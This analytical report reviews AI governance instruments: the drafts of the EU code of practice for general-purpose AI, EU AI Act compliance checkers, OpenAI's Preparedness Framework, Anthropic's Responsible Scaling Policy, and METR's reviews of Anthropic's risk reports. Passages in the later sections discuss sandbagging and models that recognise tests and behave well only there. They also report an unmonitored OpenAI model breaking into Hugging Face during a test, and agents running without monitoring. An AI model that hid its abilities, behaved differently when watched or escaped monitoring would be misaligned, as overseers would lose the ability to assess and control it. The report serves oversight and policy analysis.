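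A total score can also hide a single severe risk. A small, simple system that can wrongly take away somebody's income may score low on project size, algorithm complexity and data volume, and those low scores offset the high ones on harm. A rule that put any system with a severe and irreversible effect at Level III or above, whatever its total, would prevent this.

The four levels are also a coarse measure. If departments' systems were spread evenly across them, two systems drawn at random would have different levels 75% of the time. If half were at Level I and half at Level II, the figure would be 50%, and no system would need a human to make the final decision. Publishing the answers preserves the finer differences, but readers must go through about a hundred answers per system to see them.

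Canada expanded its checks for unequal effects on different groups by adding questions about people with disabilities, while OMB cut its own back by removing its separate practices on discrimination. Neither government had published evidence on how often such questions exposed a faulty system, so the difference reflects what each wanted its agencies to look for.

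## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The US and Canadian checklists mostly concern organisations that use AI. The European Union has also written detailed rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The Act only briefly describes the duties of these models' providers. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that a code of practice supplies the details.

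Signing the code is voluntary, and providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in some other way. But signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, still has to obey the Act.

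The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company with such a model must write a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit the risks, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done voluntarily. It must also write a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

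### Four versions in eight months

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published three drafts before the final text:

| Version | Commitments | Measures | Performance indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 22 | 57 | 0 |
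| Second draft, December 2024 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 18 | 9 on transparency and copyright, plus those on safety | 0 |
| Final text, July 2025 | 12 | 40 | 0 |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) used the terms "measures" and "sub-measures" for what were later called commitments and measures. It had no performance indicators because the drafters ran short of time. Five weeks later, they added 65 indicators.

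Of the 12 final commitments, one concerns transparency, one copyright and ten safety and security. The fall from 21 to 12 exaggerates the loss, because much of it comes from mergers. The second draft, for example, had one commitment to write a safety framework, another to check whether the company was following it, and a third that included sending updates to the AI Office. All of these duties now fall under a single commitment. But Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the final text has less detail on what a framework should contain and relies more on general principles.

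### The performance indicators

A performance indicator was a figure or a document that would show whether a company had carried out a measure. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), 25 of the 65 indicators had numerical targets. These are some of the targets for tests of the most serious risks:

| Indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that use state-of-the-art methods | 80% |
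| Share of evaluations that somebody has reproduced | 50% |
| Share of evaluations repeated every six months | 100% |
| Engineering hours spent on bringing out the model's full abilities, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% |

The engineering hours matter because a model can seem harmless if its testers make little effort to bring out its full capabilities. With these figures, the AI Office could have compared companies directly and noticed if one spent 5% where others spent 75%. Without them, it has to infer such differences from descriptions that each company writes in its own way.

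The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped every indicator. The drafters said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final code.

The indicators would probably have revealed less than their number suggests. Nine of the 25 targets were 100%, and if nearly every company reported reaching them, a ceiling effect would have made the figures useless for comparison. Many of the 40 indicators without a target only required a company to have a certain document. One indicator counted a positive result in a company's assessment of its own framework as a success, which would have rewarded lenient assessments.

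Companies could also have improved some figures by testing less. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations for a serious risk, and six of them use state-of-the-art methods. Its figure is 60%, below the target of 80%. If it drops three of the four weaker evaluations, the figure rises to six out of seven, or 86%, which meets the target.

The evidence that replaced the indicators is harder to manipulate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires a model report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reader of these samples might discover, for example, that a software bug kept stopping the model before it could finish a dangerous task, which would make the model look less capable than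 it is.

Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault but not an occasional one. If a fault affects half of runs, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). If it affects 10% of runs, the chance is 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples to reach 95%. The code requires companies to supply more samples if the office asks.

The AI Office is therefore more likely to catch a badly run evaluation under the final text than under the indicators, but less likely to see which company makes the least effort.

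### Outside evaluation before release

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, either by the AI Office or by other outside evaluators. The AI Office could then have compared the outside results with the company's own for each new model.

The second draft limited the requirement for outside assessment to risks that a company lacked the expertise to assess itself, or for which it couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why.

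The final text has similar exceptions. A company needs outside evaluators before release unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process, or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

The exception for similar models could remove the outside check in the cases where it would be most useful. Suppose a new model has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked, and the company's tests and an outsider's tests each have an independent 0.6 chance of detecting it. If every model gets both sets of tests, the chance that at least one detects the ability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. But if the company's own tests find nothing new, it may sincerely conclude that its model is similar to the last one and skip the outside evaluation. Outsiders then examine only models in which the company has already found the ability, so the overall chance of detection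 falls to 0.6.

This is a worst case, because the company has to justify the exception in its model report, and the AI Office can challenge it. The exception is also useful, because companies release many minor updates and qualified evaluators are scarce. A full outside evaluation of each update would take time that evaluators could spend on models that really are new.

Outsiders can also test a model after its release. The code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. However, the exception for similar models applies here too, so one mistaken judgement by the company can remove both checks.

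### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

The first draft listed "large-scale discrimination" among six systemic risks and required all companies to assess it. The second draft kept it but excluded deliberate misuse. Both drafts covered only illegal discrimination. Each company would have had to define the level of discrimination it considered unacceptable and test its model against that level. The draft also required companies to consider privacy violations, surveillance and sexual images made without consent when they looked for further risks.

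The third draft took discrimination off the compulsory list, and the final text didn't put it back. The four risks that every company must now assess are these:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

The code still covers fundamental rights, but in more general terms. When a company looks for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, it must consider risks to fundamental rights and decide whether its model poses any that are systemic. The code requires measurable risk levels for the four compulsory risks, but a company can use different criteria for any other systemic risk if levels aren't suitable.

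Suppose a model consistently gives lower ratings to job applications from people with foreign names. Under the second draft, the AI Office would have received discrimination test results from every company and could have seen that this model did worse than the rest. Under the final text, the company may conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model and never test for it. The company still has to describe how it looked for risks, so the AI Office can question its reasoning, but may have no test result to check that reasoning against.

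There is a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but small, simple models can also discriminate. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, where a test can reflect how an employer uses the software. But those rules leave the testing to the companies that build products on a model. If 500 companies use the same biased model, each has to find the same fault separately. The second draft warned that a model could pass illegal patterns on to many products.

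### What became stricter

Several provisions moved in the other direction between the second draft and the final text, though not all of them did:

| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Company describes when it will not proceed | Company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Samples of test output in model reports | None required | At least five per evaluation |
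| Outside evaluators after release | Access to the released model | Free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Wait before evaluators can publish | 60 days | Normally no more than 30 business days |
| Regular review of the safety framework | Every six months | Every 12 months |
| Protection against theft of the model | Fixed level, aimed at well-resourced criminals and insiders | Company defines the attackers, who must include outsiders and insiders |

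The last two changes made the code more lenient. Letting each company define the attackers it expects makes companies harder to compare, just as the blanks in NIST's revised security standard do. The final text limits this freedom by listing security measures that companies must adopt or replace with something equivalent.

The copyright chapter also became stricter in places. Machine-readable signals let website owners tell AI companies not to use their content. The best known is robots.txt, a file with instructions for the programs that collect web pages. The second draft required companies to obey robots.txt, but only to make "best efforts" to identify and obey other signals and to prevent a model from reproducing protected works.

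The final chapter drops this wording. Companies must obey other signals if they are recognised standards or widely used, and must have technical safeguards against infringing output. Previously, a company that ignored a signal could have defended itself by citing its efforts, but now the AI Office mainly has to establish that the signal was there and the company ignored it. Andrews reports that signatories also promise not to get around paywalls and similar barriers.

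The final text dropped a duty to check data acquired from others. The second draft required companies to seek assurances about copyright from the suppliers of private data sets, and to examine random samples if the assurances were inadequate. Without that duty, the AI Office is less likely to learn when a company respects every signal in its own data collection but buys a data set from a supplier that ignored them.

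### Who asked for the changes

The drafters left an unusually clear record of the objections they had received. The second draft contains boxes that explain its changes, including these:

| Provision in the first draft | Change | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Only for certain risks | Too few assessors; could amount to pre-approval |
| AI Office receives the model report before the release decision | Report due at release | Could amount to pre-approval |
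| AI Office receives the same report that the company used for its decision | Dropped | Onerous; could discourage internal research |
| Company publishes its model reports | Summaries such as model cards can take their place | Too burdensome; goes beyond the Act |

The drafters attribute all of these objections to providers, except the one about sending the same report, which they attribute to "some respondents". This is better evidence of lobbying than a match between comments and deletions alone, because the drafters themselves connect the two. It doesn't show that the drafters were wrong to agree. On outside testing, they compromised between stakeholders who wanted stricter requirements and others who wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary.

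The most suspicious deletion is the duty to send the regulator the same report that a company's managers receive. Sending an existing document takes almost no work, and the duty would have exposed a company that wrote a worried report for its managers and a reassuring one for the regulator. The deletion therefore points to lobbying more than to a concern about burden. The objection to the duty did have some merit, because if anything staff wrote about a risk might reach the AI Office, a company's lawyers might insist on approving such research first, and the company would then discover less.

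Providers had better access to the drafters than most participants. Everyone could submit written comments, and the drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, but they also held special workshops for providers throughout the process. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the drafters planned additional workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models. Providers know which measures they can carry out, which is a practical reason to consult them most closely, but they are also the companies the code is meant to check.

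The final round was more contentious. Andrews describes a letter in which several members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements on public transparency and weakened measures on risk. They also objected that Parliament had not seen these changes, although most providers had "reportedly" received the full text. If so, providers had a chance to object to specific wording that lawmakers had not seen, though this doesn't prove that providers asked for the removals.

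Brando Benifei, one of the signatories, said that providers had won important concessions but that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the final code too prescriptive. Trade groups seldom call a rule too lenient, so that complaint alone means little, but the association also acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures and said that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse. Both sides therefore describe much the same outcome, with lighter safety rules and heavier copyright rules.

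No company had yet used the code, so experience with it can't explain any of the cuts. The drafters said they shortened the structure to simplify it, which fits a wish to reduce burden. Fear of pre-approval is a different motive, because the companies that raised it worried less about the hours a report would take than about a regulator being able to delay a release.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

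The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

These powers could make up for some of what the code lost. If a company's report contains no test for discrimination, the Commission can get access to the model and have someone run one. But this finds only the faults the Commission thinks to look for, whereas a standard item gets an answer from every company. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge whether the model reports give the Commission enough reason to use them.

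The Commission has also tried to reduce the paperwork that the Act requires. In November 2025 it proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. These would let "small mid-caps", which have up to about 750 employees, write simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems, as the Act already allowed small and medium-sized companies to do. The amendments would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

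Samwald and colleagues make a similar concession in the code, allowing small companies and small mid-caps to include less detail in their model reports. Few companies of that size train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the effect on the safety chapter is probably small. The effect could be larger for high-risk systems, because a small company can easily build recruitment software that affects thousands of people.

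The Commission also proposed to end the original Act's requirement that providers register in an EU database the systems they have judged not to be high-risk. Under the Act, a system used in a sensitive area such as recruitment isn't high-risk if its provider concludes that it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider would still have to document its reasons. Registration takes little time and gives outsiders a list of the companies that have declared themselves exempt. New York has no such list for its hiring law, so researchers there couldn't tell whether a missing audit was a violation.

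### Automated compliance checkers

The companies that sign the code have legal departments, but many smaller companies use free online tools that reduce the AI Act's 113 articles to a short questionnaire or a conversation with a chatbot. The most popular of these tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of these tools, which they had selected from 45. They picked 18 articles of the Act and recorded which of them each tool covered:

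| Subject | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Whether a use is prohibited | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk | 9 |
| Duties of all general-purpose model providers | 7 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | 6 |
| Record-keeping for high-risk systems | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 4 |

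Companies can therefore use most of the tools to find out which category they are in, but far fewer tools cover what they must then do. A few questions can establish that a company makes recruitment software, but someone has to inspect the software's records to determine whether they are adequate. Only four of the 12 tools mention record-keeping.

Tao and colleagues also entered six invented cases, such as a spam filter and a system that ranks job applicants, into the eight tools that use questionnaires. Average report length ranged from 46 to 1,023 words across the tools. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a qualifying word such as "may" or "likely", compared with 83% for the Commission's own tool. Some of this caution is justified, because how the law applies often depends on facts that the tool doesn't have. A more useful report would name the missing fact and explain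 how it would change the answer.

The reports also gave little practical guidance. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76%) contained no instruction to carry out. Most of the 168 named a legal duty, so a company would at least learn that the duty existed.

The chatbots had a different weakness in that their answers were inconsistent. One wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The objection was correct, but a company that wants a lighter classification could also object to a correct answer. In another test, the same prompt produced a wrong answer with one underlying model and the right answer with a newer one.

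The researchers inspected the original 45 tools in September 2025, and some may have improved since. They also didn't establish the correct legal answer for every case, so the table shows which subjects a tool covers, not how often it is right. Some of the tools are meant only to classify a system, and many do cover that step. But a company may read the classification as a sign that nothing is wrong and never check the duties that come with it.

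## Safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in late 2023, well before the EU code called for one. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its AI models for and the steps it will take if a model has them. The company writes the framework, runs the tests, grades the results and decides what to release, and it can rewrite the framework at any time. Lobbying is one of the usual explanations for an instrument becoming shorter, but here the company being assessed can shorten the text itself without lobbying anyone.

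### From a test score to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides a decision about a model into five steps. For biological and chemical weapons, they work like this:

1. OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole production process without a human.
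2. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. If the model is High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it is Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development.
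5. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A test score doesn't determine the level by itself. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, which is sensible because answering questions about laboratory problems is only a proxy for helping somebody make a weapon. But an outsider who knew every score still couldn't work out the level.

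To bring out a model's full abilities, OpenAI tests a variant that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do later.

In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI promised new tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Version 2 mostly ties tests to releases, with tests during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

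### Four levels become two

OpenAI (2023) introduced the framework in December 2023 with four categories of risk, each graded Low, Medium, High or Critical. Version 2 keeps only High and Critical, and rearranges the categories:

| Category in version 1 | In version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Kept |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological kept; the other two become a research category |
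| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement kept; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories |
| Persuasion | Moved out of the framework |

OpenAI studies its five research categories but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. Two of the categories are new, undermining safeguards and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

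OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, and now handles it by restricting political uses and investigating influence campaigns. Those measures can catch people who misuse a model after its release, but a persuasion test could have shown beforehand how much the model would help them.

Requiring a risk to be measurable also leaves out dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. A model that sandbags could appear harmless in all three remaining categories. OpenAI plans to find tests that overcome sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can really do.

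OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names six releases that it had reported on under the first version. The system cards, which are the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, gave them these ratings:

| Release | Cybersecurity | Weapons | Persuasion | Autonomy | Regraded under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Below High |
| o1 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Below High |
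| Operator | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Below High |
| o3-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Below High |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Below High |
| GPT-4.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Below High |

The regrading is valid even though OpenAI also reworded the thresholds, because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that none of its models so far was capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards.

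The six models form 15 pairs. The old category ratings distinguished the models in 13 of them, and the new ratings in none. However, the old overall rating, which was the highest of the four category ratings, also distinguished none, because it was Medium for every model. Without the Persuasion category, GPT-4o and Operator would have been rated Low overall, and the overall rating would have distinguished eight pairs.

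OpenAI says it removed the Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is accurate, because OpenAI could release a model with either rating under the first version of the framework. Removing them therefore changes no decision. A wish to reduce work explains little of the change, since staff still have to run the tests and leaving out a label saves no time.

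The argument for keeping Medium is that it warned people outside the company. In biology, OpenAI gave its first Medium to o1-preview in September 2024 and its first High to ChatGPT agent ten months later, in July 2025. In cybersecurity, the gap was twelve months, from deep research in February 2025 to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A government or a software company could have used that time to prepare.

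OpenAI can also give such a warning in words. In the system card for o3, the first release under version 2, OpenAI rated the model below High but warned that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological weapons. This warning is more useful than a Medium rating, which could mean anything from slightly worrying to nearly High. But it is optional, whereas version 1 required OpenAI to give every model a level.

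In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, finds the new version better organised and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also gives much more attention to models that cause harm on their own initiative while OpenAI uses them internally. But he considers the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. He also worries about the cybersecurity thresholds.

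### The first model rated Critical

Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

The standard was still missing when a model first came close to the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and its largest training run. OpenAI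 also announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The threshold did lead to an expensive action, unlike most of the instruments in the earlier cases. The Hugging Face breach is less reassuring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on a model's estimated ability, an underestimate also removes the monitoring that might have exposed it. The "similarly safe" exception in the EU code has the same weakness.

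OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as a model called Sol. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using about 20% more computing.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings went from the first High to the first Critical in seven months, and every rating in between was High. Restoring Low and Medium, the two levels OpenAI removed, would not have helped with Astra. A new level between High and Critical, with its own monitoring requirements, would be more useful today than those two.

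### Anthropic's fixed rules

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the revisions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with tests every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for automated AI research split in two |
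| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with published risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for the company's trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

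Until 2026 the policy set fixed thresholds. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level standard. The first version also required testers to show that a model would stay below the threshold even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. This safety buffer was meant to keep a model from crossing the threshold unnoticed before the next test.

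Fixed rules like these make violations easy to identify. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several violations of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had run some tests without standard ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

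Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The extension was much longer than the three-day overrun, but the explanation has some merit. Suppose a rushed test has a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability and a careful one has a 90% chance. Two rushed tests in six months would detect it 75% of the time if their errors were independent, and less often if both used the same weak method. One careful test at six months is more likely to detect the ability by then, but it can't catch it at three months, when the first rushed test might have.

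The change in version 2.2 is harder to justify on such grounds. Under it, Anthropic's third-level security standard no longer had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

By early 2026 the thresholds had become difficult to apply, including one for a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Models were also reaching the top scores on its best tests. Anthropic therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though the policy didn't yet require one.

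### From thresholds to written arguments

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0) around published risk reports, though it kept some thresholds. In these reports, the company has to cover all the models in use and argue how large a danger they pose.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised more than version 3 does. It was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility.

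*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a middle position. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

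The policy became harder to check because its main output is now a written judgement. Anyone with the dates can confirm that a test was three days late, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a risk rated "low" should have been rated "moderate". The remaining thresholds can also be hard to apply. In version 3.1, the threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018–2024. Checking that requires an agreed measure of overall progress, which doesn't exist, and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

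In exchange, readers learn far more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. An expert can challenge a single claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. The report also lists reasons Anthropic might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

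*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, notes that two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". The misalignment rating went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap during those months, so it could have ticked a box for "safeguards in place" in good faith.

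*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also highlights Anthropic's disclosures that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that, in one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. No threshold in the old policy would have revealed these facts. But Anthropic decides what goes into its own report, and readers can't tell how much it left out.

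Both companies have also written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Calvin objects that Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. If regulators enforce only the legal document, a company can advertise a strict voluntary framework while being held only to a more lenient one.

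### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, provides the main outside check on these reports. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered a trial version of the format, and METR has reviewed several reports since.

Two METR reviews in 2026 raised doubts about Anthropic's evidence. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since a model may know it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

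A model that recognises tests can make even a very large test suite much less effective. Suppose Anthropic runs 100 scenarios, each with a 5% chance of exposing a misaligned model that can't tell a test from real work. Together they have a 99% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If the model recognises 90 of the scenarios and behaves well in those, only the other ten can expose it, and the chance falls to 40%. In both cases, the published result for a model that passed would be 100 clean scenarios.

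The most detailed criticism came on 20 October, from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mostly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

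That matters because the limits are temporary. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. The case for low risk from a more capable model has to rest on alignment and safeguards, and the reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

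The reviewers accepted the grade but doubted the instrument's detection power. If a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a clean assessment lowers that to about 1% if the detection power is 0.9, but only to about 7% if it is 0.3.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and examined Anthropic's argument without testing the models again. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

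METR had much better access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found that the August report had understated the acceleration. It thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based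 on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This is the closest these frameworks have come to an independent re-check, and it cast doubt on the original report within three months. METR said only that a crossing was plausible, and researchers at both organisations remain uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic misjudged the threshold in August. But an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action in time, so even a short delay makes it less useful.

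Faster progress also makes any fixed timetable less protective. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 came six months apart. If progress doubles in speed, six months bring as much progress as a year did at the earlier speed, and four times as much as a three-month test interval did. METR's findings also arrived late. Its October and November reviews covered models from July, and Anthropic was close to releasing their successors by the time of the reviews.

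### What outside auditors could add

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to the idea at once. Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and no longer had a veto over publication.

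This kind of access addresses the biggest weakness of the October review. An evaluator who can look at the monitoring system doesn't have to rely on the company's description of it, and could find an eleven-month gap that nobody had written down. Embedded evaluators could also run the oral examinations of researchers that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield suggest.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. He adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

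Six full-time staff work a total of about 11,000 hours a year. At one public company, whose audit committee member GAO quoted, auditors spent 8,000 hours in 2024 testing internal controls alone. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, that company was not building a technology its own leaders consider dangerous.

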